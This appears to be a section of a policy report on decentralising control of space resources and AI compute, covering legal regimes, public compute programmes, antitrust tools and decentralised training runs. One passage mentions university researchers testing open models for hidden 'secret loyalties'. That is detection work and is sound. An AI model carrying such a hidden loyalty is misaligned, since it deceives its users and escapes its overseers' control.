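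Trusts create their own problem for decentralisation, because the trustees decide how people use the resources until the trust releases them. The managers of a single trust for all of space would control more than any company or government does today. Peterson and colleagues mention a possible model that avoids this, Poland's privatisation of state companies in the 1990s. Poland spread much of the ownership among competing investment funds and gave 27 million people vouchers for shares in the funds. Each company had one fund mainly responsible for modernising it. Competing trusts for space would keep any one manager from controlling everything, as long as the managers were independent.

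### Would equal shares work?

Peterson and colleagues use the Coase theorem to support Inheritance Day. According to the theorem, if owners have clear titles and can bargain at no cost, they will trade until nobody can gain without someone else losing, no matter who owned the resources at first. For example, a person who can't use an asteroid will sell it to a company that can.

But bargaining with eight billion owners would be very expensive. If a million people owned parts of one asteroid, a mining company might need all of them to agree, and each would have a reason to hold out for more. Peterson and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem ignores such costs. A fund could negotiate on the owners' behalf, but then its managers would control the resources.

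The theorem also concerns efficiency rather than power. An outcome can be efficient even when one person owns everything, since no one else can gain unless that person loses. If trade leads to efficient use from any starting point, the theorem gives no reason to start with equal shares. The case for equal shares has to rest on fairness or on the bargaining power people would have before they sold, and resale could undo the equal division entirely.

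Defining an equal share is also difficult. Drexler left the problem to lawyers, and Peterson and colleagues call it unsolved. Asteroids differ in metal content, distance and orbit, and people value them differently. Two people can use the rule "I cut, you choose", in which one divides the resources and the other picks first. In 2016 the computer scientists Haris Aziz and Simon Mackenzie published a procedure that lets any number of people divide something so that nobody prefers another's share. But the upper limit they proved for the number of steps is enormous even for a handful of people.

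The Sun's energy, or shares in a company that owns all of space, would be much easier to divide because every unit is the same. One person's equal share of the Sun's output would be more than two thousand times the energy all of humanity uses now, so even a very unequal division might leave everyone rich. But like Alaska's oil dividend, it would give them no control over the source of the money.

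Enforcement is probably the biggest weakness of Inheritance Day. In *Re: Land rights*, a message to an internet mailing list, Hal Finney (2001) pointed out that owners on Earth would struggle to enforce claims to distant property, while settlers on the spot could see and stop intruders. He thought a race might happen whatever people had agreed, with settlers turning asteroids into fortresses and the deeds back on Earth becoming "so much worthless paper".

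In 1493 Pope Alexander VI drew a line through the Atlantic and granted Spain the newly found lands to the west of it. Spain and Portugal moved the line by treaty the next year. The people already living in these lands never had a say. The titles held only where someone was able and willing to defend them, and France, England and the Netherlands later founded colonies on the Spanish side.

Drexler wrote that Inheritance Day would work only if "active shields", automated defence systems, protected people from aggression and theft. Peterson and colleagues describe such a shield as a network of machines that watch one another, built to a public design and switched on by all sides at once. The shield would have an effective monopoly of force, which could protect eight billion owners, but anyone who gained control of it could take all their property. The first-strike trap described earlier also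 applies, since one side might finish its system before the others.

### What the law allows now

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from appropriating outer space or celestial bodies "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means". Governments disagree about whether this prevents a company from keeping what it mines. A 2015 US law lets American companies own and sell resources they extract in space, but not the asteroids they mine. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have since passed similar laws. The Artemis Accords, principles that the United States launched in 2020, endorse the same view.

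| Rules | Who may take resources | Who else gets a share | Position in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outer Space Treaty (1967) | Disputed | Nobody has a fixed share | Over 110 parties, including the United States, Russia and China |
| Moon Agreement (1979) | Left to a future international system | All parties, with special regard for poorer countries | Fewer than 20 parties, no leading space power among them |
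| National space-mining laws | Companies with a licence | Nobody by right | In force in at least four countries |
| Artemis Accords (2020) | Signatories accept extraction as lawful | Nobody has a fixed share | About 60 signatories, not including China or Russia; not binding |
| Seabed rules (1982 and 1994) | Companies with an international contract | All countries, through an international authority | No rules for commercial mining at the start of the year |

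In practice these rules favour whoever reaches a resource first, which Drexler wanted to avoid. They set no limit on how much sunlight one actor may collect. The Outer Space Treaty requires countries to respect one another's interests and to supervise their companies, but any country can leave the treaty with a year's notice. A United Nations working group is drafting principles for the use of space resources and is due to finish in 2027.

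Inheritance Day would need a new treaty. No country can own an asteroid under the Outer Space Treaty, so none can give its citizens title to one. Drexler cited a treaty that declared space the common heritage of mankind, but that phrase comes from the Moon Agreement, which hardly any country with a large space programme has joined. The Outer Space Treaty calls the exploration and use of space "the province of all mankind", a weaker phrase that gives no one a share.

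The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea goes further towards sharing. Under it, minerals on the seabed beyond national limits belong to humanity as a whole, and the International Seabed Authority issues contracts for them. A company that wants to mine must propose an area large enough for two mines and divide it into two parts of equal estimated value. The Authority then chooses one part to reserve for developing countries or for its own international mining company.

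The United States never joined the convention. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for mining in international waters under a 1980 American law, and a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company applied within days. In January 2026 the US ocean agency, NOAA, adopted a faster procedure that combines exploration and mining applications. China and many other members of the Authority object that no country may issue such permits alone. If American companies start mining anyway, other countries can refuse to buy the metal, but they can't easily stop the ships. A treaty that shared out space could fail the same way if the country most able to reach the resources refused to sign.

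Satellite orbits are the nearest working example of equal shares in space. Since 1988 the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, has reserved at least one position in high orbit, along with radio frequencies, for every member country. Many poorer countries have never put a satellite in theirs. Most other orbits and frequencies go to whoever files and launches first, and SpaceX now operates well over half of all active satellites.

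## Ways of spreading the ownership of compute

Data centres, unlike asteroids, already have owners. A government that wants more independent holders can fund computing hardware for new owners or require current owners to sell some of theirs. It can also leave ownership unchanged and regulate how owners treat customers, or give everyone a right to some computing time. For scale, OpenAI had an estimated 1.74 million H100 equivalents in December 2025.

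### Public compute in the United States

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives American researchers access to computing power, data and AI models. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal research funder, launched it as a pilot in January 2024 with partners such as Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft. GovExec (2026) reports that the pilot was due to expire in January 2026 and that NSF is now making the resource permanent.

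As part of that change, NSF awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run an operations centre, according to Bruch (2026). The award pays mainly for coordination. NSF says the centre will run the national portal and coordinate the universities, government laboratories and companies that provide resources. These organisations still control their own machines and can stop contributing them. The pilot began with the equivalent of about 5,000 H100s, or 0.3 per cent of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

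California's CalCompute could spread control more widely, because a 2025 state law calls for a fully owned and hosted cloud platform, if possible within the University of California. A public university would then own the chips and decide who used them. So far CalCompute has no chips. The law, as published on Counsel Stack, requires a state consortium to send the legislature a plan covering costs, possible funding and governance by 1 January 2027. In August 2026, the state's register of agency reports listed no plan as filed (California Agency Reports, *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*). Nobody can build the platform until the legislature funds it, and later legislatures could cut its funding.

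### Europe's AI factories and gigafactories

The European Union's supercomputing body, EuroHPC, oversees 19 "AI factories" in 16 countries, at a cost of €2.6 billion. The factories are supercomputing centres that give researchers and small companies computing time and technical help. Public bodies own most of the machines, so no cloud company can close users' accounts on those. But the largest factory has only 25,000 advanced processors, according to Agence Europe, or about 1.4 per cent of OpenAI's compute.

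In July 2026 EuroHPC invited bids for up to seven much larger "gigafactories". Preliminary slides from EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories Info session* (2026) set minimum sizes in H100 equivalents:

| Type of site | Number planned | First phase, each | Second phase, each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medium | 4 | 25,000 | 75,000 |
| Large | 3 | 40,000 | 100,000 |

The final call kept the same proportions, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026), an EU website. If bidders build all seven sites at the minimum size, the sites will total 220,000 H100 equivalents in the first phase and 600,000 in the second. That is about a third of what OpenAI already used in 2025, split among up to seven operators.

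Even one large site could train a capable model. If 100,000 H100s trained a single model for three months at 40 per cent of their peak speed, they would perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly 15 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Frontier developers will probably be training with far more compute by the time any gigafactory opens.

Private consortia will build and run the gigafactories, while the EU and national governments buy computing time from them. The Council of the European Union (2025) limited the EU's purchase at each site to 17 per cent of the capital cost of its computing equipment. The host country can match this, so the public might get about a third of the capacity, for five years. The operator can sell the rest to other customers. According to EuroHPC's slides, large international cloud companies can buy capacity and keep "operational autonomy"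 over it. Amazon or Google could therefore run part of a site, even though the gigafactories are meant to reduce Europe's dependence on them.

European governments would still have some control. According to the slides, the lead member of each consortium must be under EU control. A consortium would also need approval from a public governance body before substantially changing who controls the site or what its strategic purpose is. That should make it harder for a foreign company to buy control of a site.

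The gigafactories have a headline budget of €30 billion, including €20 billion from private investors, but *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (Stan, 2026) put the money committed at only about €1 billion. This matches the EU's maximum contribution to the first phase, which is €100 million for each medium site and €200 million for each large one. The EU would add up to €4 billion in the second phase, mostly from a budget that doesn't start until 2028, and national governments would match the EU's contributions in both phases. At the rate Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to invest in 2026, they would spend the gigafactories' entire budget in less than three weeks.

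Bidding has gone slowly. Nobody had submitted an offer by 22 October, according to unnamed sources in Infobae's *Bruselas aplaza al 3 de diciembre la convocatoria para las gigafactorías* (2026). This is only weak evidence of a lack of interest, because bidders for large projects often wait until the deadline. EuroHPC later extended the deadline for medium sites to 4 February 2027 to give governments time to finish their budget procedures (EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026)). El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* gives 30 December as the latest deadline for large sites.

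The European commissioner Henna Virkkunen called the delays very regrettable but hoped work could start within a year, according to ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026). She said the Commission had expected four or five candidates but received 77. Winners will have up to 18 months from signing to begin operating, so the first sites may not open until 2028.

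### India's subsidised rental

The IndiaAI Mission pays part of the cost of renting chips for start-ups, researchers and public bodies. Approved companies, such as Yotta and Jio, own the chips. The Indian cabinet approved the mission in March 2024 with a budget of ₹10,372 crore, about $1.25 billion, over five years. By late 2025 the scheme offered about 38,000 chips, and in February 2026 the government announced another 20,000. The chips come from several makers and vary in speed, but if all 38,000 were H100s, they would amount to about 2 per cent of OpenAI's compute.

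Officials can stop the subsidy, but only the companies can directly switch off the machines. The scheme supports more than a dozen Indian owners, which count as several independent holders if the threat is an American company trying to dominate other countries. They would be much less independent if the threat were the Indian government, which can give all of them orders.

### National compute

Many governments want "sovereign" compute, meaning compute that foreigners can't control. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), by Zoe Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Boxi Wu, separates three meanings of the term. The data centres may be on a country's territory, its own companies may own them, or its own companies may design the chips. The paper's survey of leading public cloud providers found AI computing hubs in only about 30 countries. American companies operated 87 of the hubs, Chinese companies 39 and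 European companies six, and most of the chips were Nvidia's.

Most countries with AI compute on their soil therefore don't own it. Like the Compute North and Compute South census, the count leaves out government supercomputers and the machines companies keep for their own use. It also gives a small hub the same weight as a large one.

Reliance on foreign-owned computing services has already caused trouble in India. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended the email and office software of Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, because of European Union sanctions that India had not adopted. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services about a week later. An American cloud company could suspend access to rented AI chips in the same way.

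Switzerland offers a better example of national control. Its national supercomputing centre owns and runs Alps, a machine with more than 10,000 Nvidia chips. Swiss public universities used it to train Apertus, an open language model they released in 2025. No foreign cloud company could have stopped the training by closing an account. But Alps has only about 0.6 per cent as much compute as OpenAI was using, and Apertus was well behind the best commercial models. National ownership also does not protect citizens from a government that wants to use the machines against them.

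### Competition law

In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2023), American law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue that AI shares features with railways, telephone networks and electricity, industries in which a few firms control facilities that others need. Governments have long restricted which businesses such firms may enter and required them to treat customers equally. Narechania and Sitaraman propose using the same rules to limit the power of existing owners in AI, alongside publicly run alternatives.

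Merger control is the most familiar tool. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued to stop Nvidia from buying Arm, whose chip designs many of Nvidia's competitors use, and Nvidia dropped the deal the next year. But regulators may have no merger to block. Google became the largest owner of compute mainly by building its own data centres. In December 2025 Nvidia licensed technology from Groq, a rival chip designer, and hired its chief executive without buying the company.

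Partnerships are also difficult to police. In January 2025 an FTC staff report found that investment deals between cloud companies and AI developers gave the investors some rights over the developers and required the developers to spend much of the money on the investors' own clouds. Two months later Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided that Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but had not gained control of it, so the partnership did not qualify for a merger investigation. The same month, the US Justice Department dropped its demand that Google sell its stakes in AI companies such as Anthropic, and asked instead for advance notice of future investments.

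Separation would go further and forbid a cloud company from developing models that compete with its customers' models. Google, for example, would have to split its data centres from Google DeepMind. The new cloud company would no longer have a reason to favour DeepMind over Anthropic. It would also be independent of DeepMind and could block it by refusing to rent it machines. But the cloud company would still own about a quarter of the world's AI compute, so separation would divide cloud businesses from model developers without making the ownership of compute any more even.

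A duty to serve all customers on equal terms would not change who owns compute. It could stop a cloud company from giving its own developers the newest chips first, or from overcharging a rival. But it would limit the company's power to refuse service to someone trying to dominate. A law could allow refusals on safety grounds, but someone would have to decide which refusals were genuine.

A duty to serve customers is hard to enforce when another government can forbid the supplier to sell to them. In 2020 China's regulator allowed the chip supplier Nvidia to buy the networking company Mellanox on condition that Nvidia kept supplying China on fair and non-discriminatory terms. The United States later banned Nvidia from selling its best chips there. In September 2025 the Chinese regulator said that Nvidia appeared to have broken the conditions, but gave no details.

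In July 2025 an inquiry by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority recommended that the authority consider special rules for the cloud businesses of Amazon and Microsoft, and in November the European Commission began investigating whether to impose extra duties on the same two companies. Such rules might make it easier for customers to switch providers, but they wouldn't change who owns the chips.

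One way to spread the ownership of compute is to cap the share any one owner can hold. Texas law forbids a power-generating company to own more than 20 per cent of the generating capacity in its region. American banking law has a weaker cap. It generally stops a bank from buying another if the combined bank would hold more than 10 per cent of the country's deposits, but lets a bank pass that limit by attracting customers. A compute cap that similarly restricted only acquisitions would have done little to stop Google's growth.

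A strict worldwide cap of 20 per cent per owner would force Google to give up about a fifth of its fleet, equivalent to a million H100s. That is more than the combined minimum for all seven European gigafactories. Three owners with 20 per cent each could still form a majority, so the smallest group of owners with majority control might remain at three. A 15 per cent cap would raise that number to at least four, and a 10 per cent cap to at least six. If all the buyers were American, however, the US government would have jurisdiction over as much compute as before. No world authority exists to impose a cap, and no major competition authority appears to have proposed one for compute.

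### A personal share of compute

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested "universal basic compute" on the *All-In* podcast in May 2024. Everyone might get a share of a future model's compute instead of cash, and could use it, resell it or donate it to cancer research. In July 2025 he told the podcaster Theo Von about a version that would share out part of the world's AI output, measured in tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write.

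Epoch AI's estimate of Google's holdings implies a world total of about 20 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. Divided equally among 8 billion people, that would give each person a four-hundredth of a chip, or about 22 hours of H100 time a year, worth about $55 at a rent of $2.50 an hour. A million people could pool their shares to use 2,500 chips continuously, enough for a serious research project. But the companies that own the machines would still run them and could end the group's access.

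A dispute over the AI code editor Cursor shows how quickly a supplier can decide to withdraw access to its AI models. Shah and Kalia of Reuters report that SpaceX, which had already absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI, agreed in June 2026 to buy Cursor's maker for $60 billion in shares and completed the deal in August. Cursor's users could choose among models from several companies, including OpenAI. Two weeks after the purchase, OpenAI announced that it would end Cursor's access to its models on 12 November and provide no new ones before then.

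OpenAI's contract with Cursor let OpenAI cancel for a limited time after a change of control. OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms, because Musk's companies had broken contracts before. OpenAI had worked with Cursor for nearly four years and did not accuse the developers who used Cursor of wrongdoing.

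OpenAI never carried out the cutoff. It extended access when the deadline arrived, then announced a new agreement on 2 December (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*). Cursor, now called Grok Build, also gained access to OpenAI's more capable Astra models, under stricter terms for how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs. Neither company disclosed the financial terms, according to Reuters (2026, *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*).

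Cursor was in a stronger position than most people who would receive a compute allowance. It had its own coding model, and its new owner had computing infrastructure that PitchBook (2026) put at a million H100s. Its users could also have paid OpenAI directly and connected their accounts to the editor. Even so, OpenAI alone decided whether to continue the existing arrangement. If Cursor had held copies of OpenAI's models and run them on its own chips, OpenAI could have refused it new models but could not have switched off the ones it already had.

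A legal right to compute would be safer than Cursor's contract, because a court could order the owner to restore access. Users might still lose service while they waited for a ruling. A company or government strong enough to defy the courts could ignore the ruling, so the right would offer the least protection during an attempt to seize power.

The same dispute shows why an owner's power to refuse can be useful. OpenAI threatened to withhold its models from a large rival it distrusted, and the rival ended up with stricter terms. OpenAI said that technical progress by the two companies had made the agreement possible, so it isn't clear how much the threat contributed. A duty to serve all customers equally might have prevented OpenAI from making the threat.

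### Which policies create an independent holder

The percentages below compare each scheme with the compute OpenAI used in December 2025.

| Policy | Who runs the machines | Scale | Effect on control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NAIRR | Contributing laboratories, universities and companies | 0.3% at launch | Mostly widens use |
| CalCompute | Perhaps the University of California | None yet | Would create a public holder |
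| European AI factories | Mostly public supercomputing centres | 1.4% at the largest | Small counterweights |
| European gigafactories | Private consortia under EU leadership | 34% if all reach minimum size | Up to seven modest counterweights |
| IndiaAI Mission | Private Indian companies | About 2% | Widens use and supports local owners |
| Cloud separated from model development | Independent cloud companies | No new compute | Gives clouds blocking power over developers |
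| Equal-terms duty | Present owners | No new compute | Widens use but weakens blocking power |
| Strict 20% cap | Present owners and buyers | Moves about 1 million H100 equivalents | Creates or enlarges rivals |
| Universal basic compute | Present owners | No new compute | Widens use |

None of the public schemes would have much power to block a frontier developer by withholding compute, because the developer could rent from Microsoft or Oracle instead. The schemes could act as counterweights only in combination with larger holders of compute. At full size, Europe's seven gigafactories would have about 3 per cent of the compute that existed at the end of 2025, compared with OpenAI's 10 to 15 per cent. Even if defence were as easy as attack, they would need several times their planned capacity to match OpenAI alone.

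A strict cap on compute ownership would balance power between companies more than any of the public schemes would, particularly if the buyers were outside the United States. Separating compute ownership from AI development would create the most blocking power, but developers would have no machines of their own and so would be less able to counterbalance the cloud companies.

Wider use of compute can still help people notice an attempt to dominate. University researchers with a few thousand chips can test openly released models for secret loyalties, which developers have less reason to do well on their own products. Researchers who use NAIRR can continue this work only while its contributors keep providing the machines, while those who use Europe's AI factories depend mainly on governments to keep the factories running.

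## Training one model on machines owned by many parties

Small owners of compute can also pool what they have. If universities, companies and individuals could train a frontier model together over the internet, they wouldn't need access to anyone's giant data centre. Several start-ups have trained smaller models this way since 2024.

In decentralised training, the machines belong to many independent parties. People often confuse it with what *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) calls "distributed training", in which one organisation trains a model across several distant sites, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5. Both use the same techniques. Kryś and colleagues also require that no central body coordinates decentralised training, and they noted that no project had fully achieved this.

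### Why training normally needs one cluster

Thousands of chips usually train a model by working on different pieces of text at the same time. After each step they combine their results, so that every copy of the model gets the same update. A model with 72 billion parameters (another word for weights), stored at two bytes each, takes up 144 gigabytes. Sending an update of that size over a fast office connection takes about 19 minutes:

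72 billion × 2 bytes = 144 gigabytes = 1,152 gigabits

1,152 gigabits ÷ 1 gigabit per second = 1,152 seconds ≈ 19 minutes

A step of computing takes seconds, so the chips would spend nearly all their time waiting. Over 165,000 steps, roughly the length of the 72-billion-parameter run described below, the exchanges alone would take six years. Data centres avoid this with special cables. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that chips in the same server can exchange hundreds of gigabytes a second, and separate servers can exchange tens.

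Because every chip waits for the others, one failure can stop the whole run. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Volunteers' machines would fail or disconnect far more often.

### DiLoCo, step by step

DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training, lets machines work alone for long periods between exchanges. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, developed it at Google DeepMind from an older method for training models on mobile phones. A "worker" in DiLoCo is a group of chips at one site, and each of the *k* workers has its own share of the data. One round goes as follows:

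1. Every worker copies the shared weights, θ(t−1).
2. Worker *i* trains its copy on its own data for *H* steps, without contacting the others, and ends with weights θᵢ(t).
3. It subtracts its new weights from the shared starting point: θ(t−1) − θᵢ(t).
4. The workers exchange these differences and average them: Δ(t) = (1/k) × Σᵢ [θ(t−1) − θᵢ(t)].
5. An "outer" update uses the average to change the shared weights. In its simplest form this is θ(t) = θ(t−1) − αΔ(t), where α sets the size of the change.
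6. Every worker copies the new shared weights and the next round begins.

Suppose one weight starts at 10 and three workers move it to 9.5, 9 and 8.5. The differences are 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and their average is 1. If α is 0.7, the new shared weight is 9.3. Douillard and colleagues used Nesterov momentum, an outer update that also carries over some of the movement from earlier rounds, and found that it worked better than this simple form.

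With *H* set to 500, the workers communicate 500 times less often than in ordinary training. In the main test, eight workers used DiLoCo to train a model with 150 million parameters. The model reached a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary training with the same compute and data. In a test of unreliable connections, where each worker had a 50 per cent chance of failing to send its update, perplexity rose by only 2.1 per cent.

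The models in these tests had at most 400 million parameters, and adding workers beyond eight brought little improvement. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), going from one worker to eight in later experiments reduced model quality about as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. Extending that trend suggests that 10,000 workers would need six times as much compute as a single cluster to train an equally good model, but nobody has tested DiLoCo at anything like that scale.

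### Smaller updates and split models

Workers can also make each update smaller. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes how workers on the Templar network sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 numbers in an update. They rounded each one to 2 bits and used another 12 bits to record its position. This took 64 × 14 = 896 bits, a 146-fold reduction from the 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits needed for the full set. Each worker kept a record of what it left out and added 95 per cent of it to the next update, so that small changes in a consistent direction would eventually be sent.

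At this rate, an update to the 72-billion-parameter model is about 2 gigabytes. Lidin and colleagues report that workers computed for 20 minutes at a time, then communicated for 70 seconds, with downloads limited to 500 megabits a second. These figures are hard to reconcile, because downloading 20 such updates at that speed would take more than ten minutes. They would roughly fit if the limit were 500 megabytes a second, which is much faster than most home connections.

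Every DiLoCo worker needs enough memory for the whole model, which rules out most home computers. The start-up Pluralis Research therefore splits the model's layers into stages and puts each stage on different machines. Each stage passes its results to the next, and the last stage makes the prediction. Corrections then travel back through the stages.

The results passed between stages are also large. In Pluralis's 8.6-billion-parameter model, each 4,096-token piece of text produces 4,096 × 5,120 numbers at every boundary between stages, or 671 megabits. Sending them takes over three seconds at 200 megabits a second. Avraham and colleagues designed the model so that each set of 5,120 numbers can be reconstructed from about 51, which cuts this traffic a hundredfold. Machines working on the same stage also average 5 per cent of their weights with one another every 20 steps, without pausing training.

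Splitting a model across machines should get easier as models grow. Doubling a model's width (how many numbers it uses for each token) doubles the traffic between stages but quadruples the computing within them, so machines spend a smaller share of their time communicating. However, a bigger model may also need more stages, and each one adds a delay.

Toth and Oprisa (2026), in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, go further and train each part of a model separately, with its own training objective. On a small text-prediction test, their model's error was 1.36, close to the 1.32 of a model trained in the usual way. They work for the company developing the method. A test this small is also weak evidence of how well the method would work for useful models.

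### The runs so far

Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 (2024) was the first well-known run of this kind. The model had 10 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens, using up to 112 H100 GPUs in 14 groups. Only approved participants could join. Lidin and colleagues later tested the model on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic and professional subjects. It scored 32.7 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

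Prime Intellect made INTELLECT-2 (2025) by improving Alibaba's QwQ-32B with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training reinforces the attempts that score well. More than 800 groups of machines generated the attempts. This work suits slow connections because the machines rarely need to communicate. But Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than QwQ-32B. Prime Intellect went back to centralised training for the larger INTELLECT-3.

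Nous Research's Consilience had 40 billion parameters and trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, again with approved participants only. The version from its first run scored 24.2 per cent on MMLU, no better than guessing. Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* reports that a version of this later model trained on the company's decentralised network, Psyche, beat a centrally trained version on a set of tasks, though the company made the comparison itself.

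Pluralis showed in September 2025 that home equipment could help train a model with 7.5 billion parameters. More than 1,700 consumer-grade graphics chips contributed to the model, Node0, but it trained on only 36.6 billion tokens, too few for a model of that size to be competitive.

The strongest published result is Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model that Covenant AI trained on Templar and described in March 2026. It was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone with suitable hardware could join, and at least 70 participants contributed overall, though only about 17 did so in an average round. The model scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU. Two centrally trained models, Meta's Llama 2 70B and the 65-billion-parameter K2, scored 65.6 and 65.5 per cent. Covenant-72B did worse than both on four of the other six tests.

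Covenant-72B used only a little over half the training compute of Llama 2 70B, so this is a good result. But Llama 2 dates from 2023, and the two models were trained on different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of decentralised training. Kryś and colleagues reported that start-ups in the field were aiming to match OpenAI's o3, a far more capable model, by the end of 2025.

The Pluralis-8B training run, from 14 May to 23 June 2026, split a model across home hardware. The model had 8.6 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens, according to Avraham and colleagues, or 531.8 billion, according to Pluralis' *What is Agora?*. Contributors supplied 330 machines, mostly with consumer graphics chips, which joined the network 669 times and left 607 times. The network was 63 per cent as efficient as an ordinary H100 cluster, and the model learned almost as well as one that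 Pluralis trained centrally for comparison.

Pluralis followed this in September 2026 with a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 62.4 billion tokens, which it called a systems test. Another start-up, Macrocosmos, has announced a model with a hundred billion parameters in *Orion-100B*. The company says a leading researcher told it that this kind of training was "like fighting gravity". Reaching that size answers part of the criticism, but a model's ability also depends on how much data it trains on.

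### How far behind the frontier

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections. A run's compute is therefore roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens.

Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised runs of 2025 used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ operations, about a thousandth of its estimate for the largest models, such as xAI's Grok 4. The top of that range implies about 6 × 10²⁶ operations for Grok 4. The last column of the table compares each run with that figure.

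| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Estimated operations | Grok 4 used about |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6.0 × 10²² | 10,000 times as many |
| Consilience, first run (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 2,100 times |
| Node0 (September 2025) | 7.5 billion | 36.6 billion | 1.6 × 10²¹ | 360,000 times |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1,300 times |
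| Pluralis-8B (June 2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | 23,000 times |
| Pluralis-13B (September 2026) | 13 billion | 62.4 billion | 4.9 × 10²¹ | 120,000 times |

Avraham and colleagues measured 3.1 × 10²² operations for Pluralis-8B, a little above the estimate. The gap to today's frontier models is probably larger than the table shows, since developers have released several stronger models since Grok 4. Covenant-72B used only about a fortieth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4, which was released in 2023.

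Decentralised runs have grown quickly from a very small base. Epoch AI found that the compute they used had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold a year for frontier training. If both trends continued, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years. But Covenant-72B was already under way when Epoch AI made that calculation, and Pluralis's two runs since then have been much smaller.

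Epoch AI thinks the methods could work at frontier scale, but doubts that anyone will gather enough machines this decade. It considers two precedents. Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, could at its peak have supplied about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, roughly what it took to train GPT-4. Bitcoin's miners, who are paid, own equipment and infrastructure worth about $30 billion, enough to pay for an AI data centre big enough to train a frontier model. Payment therefore seems the more likely way to gather so much compute, but it would also attract large owners, who could come to dominate the network.

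### Who checks the work, and who is in charge

An open network has to deal with participants who send useless or harmful updates. On Templar, a program called a validator applies a participant's update to the model and measures whether the model's predictions improve on a small sample of text. It also compares the improvement on data assigned to that participant with that on other data. If the update helps more with the other data, the participant gets a negative score, because they may have copied someone else's work. The validator then selects up to 20 updates for each round and scales them so that no single update can dominate.

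Participants earn rewards through Bittensor, a blockchain with its own cryptocurrency. On average, about 24 participants submitted updates in each round, and the validator used 17 of the updates. The other participants were kept in reserve and could quickly replace anyone who left.

Covenant AI still made the main decisions. It chose the data and the model's design, and when progress slowed, it changed the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. It also did the final training outside the network, turning the model into a chatbot. Participants could leave if they disagreed, but rewards gave them a reason to stay. They exchanged updates through storage run by one American company, Cloudflare, which could have interrupted the run by closing their accounts.

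Pluralis had even more control over Pluralis-8B. Its admission server checked each machine's hardware, connection and software, then assigned it to a stage. Machines had to renew their credentials regularly, so Pluralis could remove one by refusing to renew them. Only Pluralis ran the first and last stages, and only its machines averaged the weights. Early in the run, Pluralis supplied 92 per cent of the computing power, according to its public dashboard. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the run "was not decentralized", though they aim to remove the need for a central operator.

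Covenant AI published the weights of its finished model under a licence that lets anyone copy and use them, so it can't take them back. Pluralis, by contrast, wants to keep the weights divided, with no participant holding the complete model, so that contributors can charge for its use and share the income. This is still only a goal. Pluralis could assemble the whole of Pluralis-8B, because it ran machines in every stage of the model and saved copies of their weights.

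If Pluralis achieved its goal, the people holding the pieces of a model could block its use, because a model split into seven stages can't run if everyone holding one of those stages refuses to take part. That would give contributors more control than a share of the income alone, but a company or government that controlled any one stage could also stop the whole model from running.

### Does this break the hold of large data centres?

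These projects have shown that independent owners can train a useful model together without a single large cluster, but not that ordinary people can do it with home computers. Each Covenant-72B participant needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, in a server costing several hundred thousand dollars. Twenty such servers have the computing power of about 360 H100s, or 0.02 per cent of the compute OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Pluralis used home equipment but relied on its own machines for the most demanding work.

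The participants also depend on the same chip designers and factories as everyone else. Even if a finished model is free to download, running it on a large scale still takes many chips.

Large companies can use the same methods with far more chips. Kryś and colleagues expect distributed training to help leading AI companies get around limits on electricity supply and strengthen their lead. The largest training runs needed well over 100 megawatts in 2025, and Kryś and colleagues cite forecasts of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. Few places can supply that much power to one site, but a company could divide the work among several smaller sites and connect them with unused fibre-optic cable.

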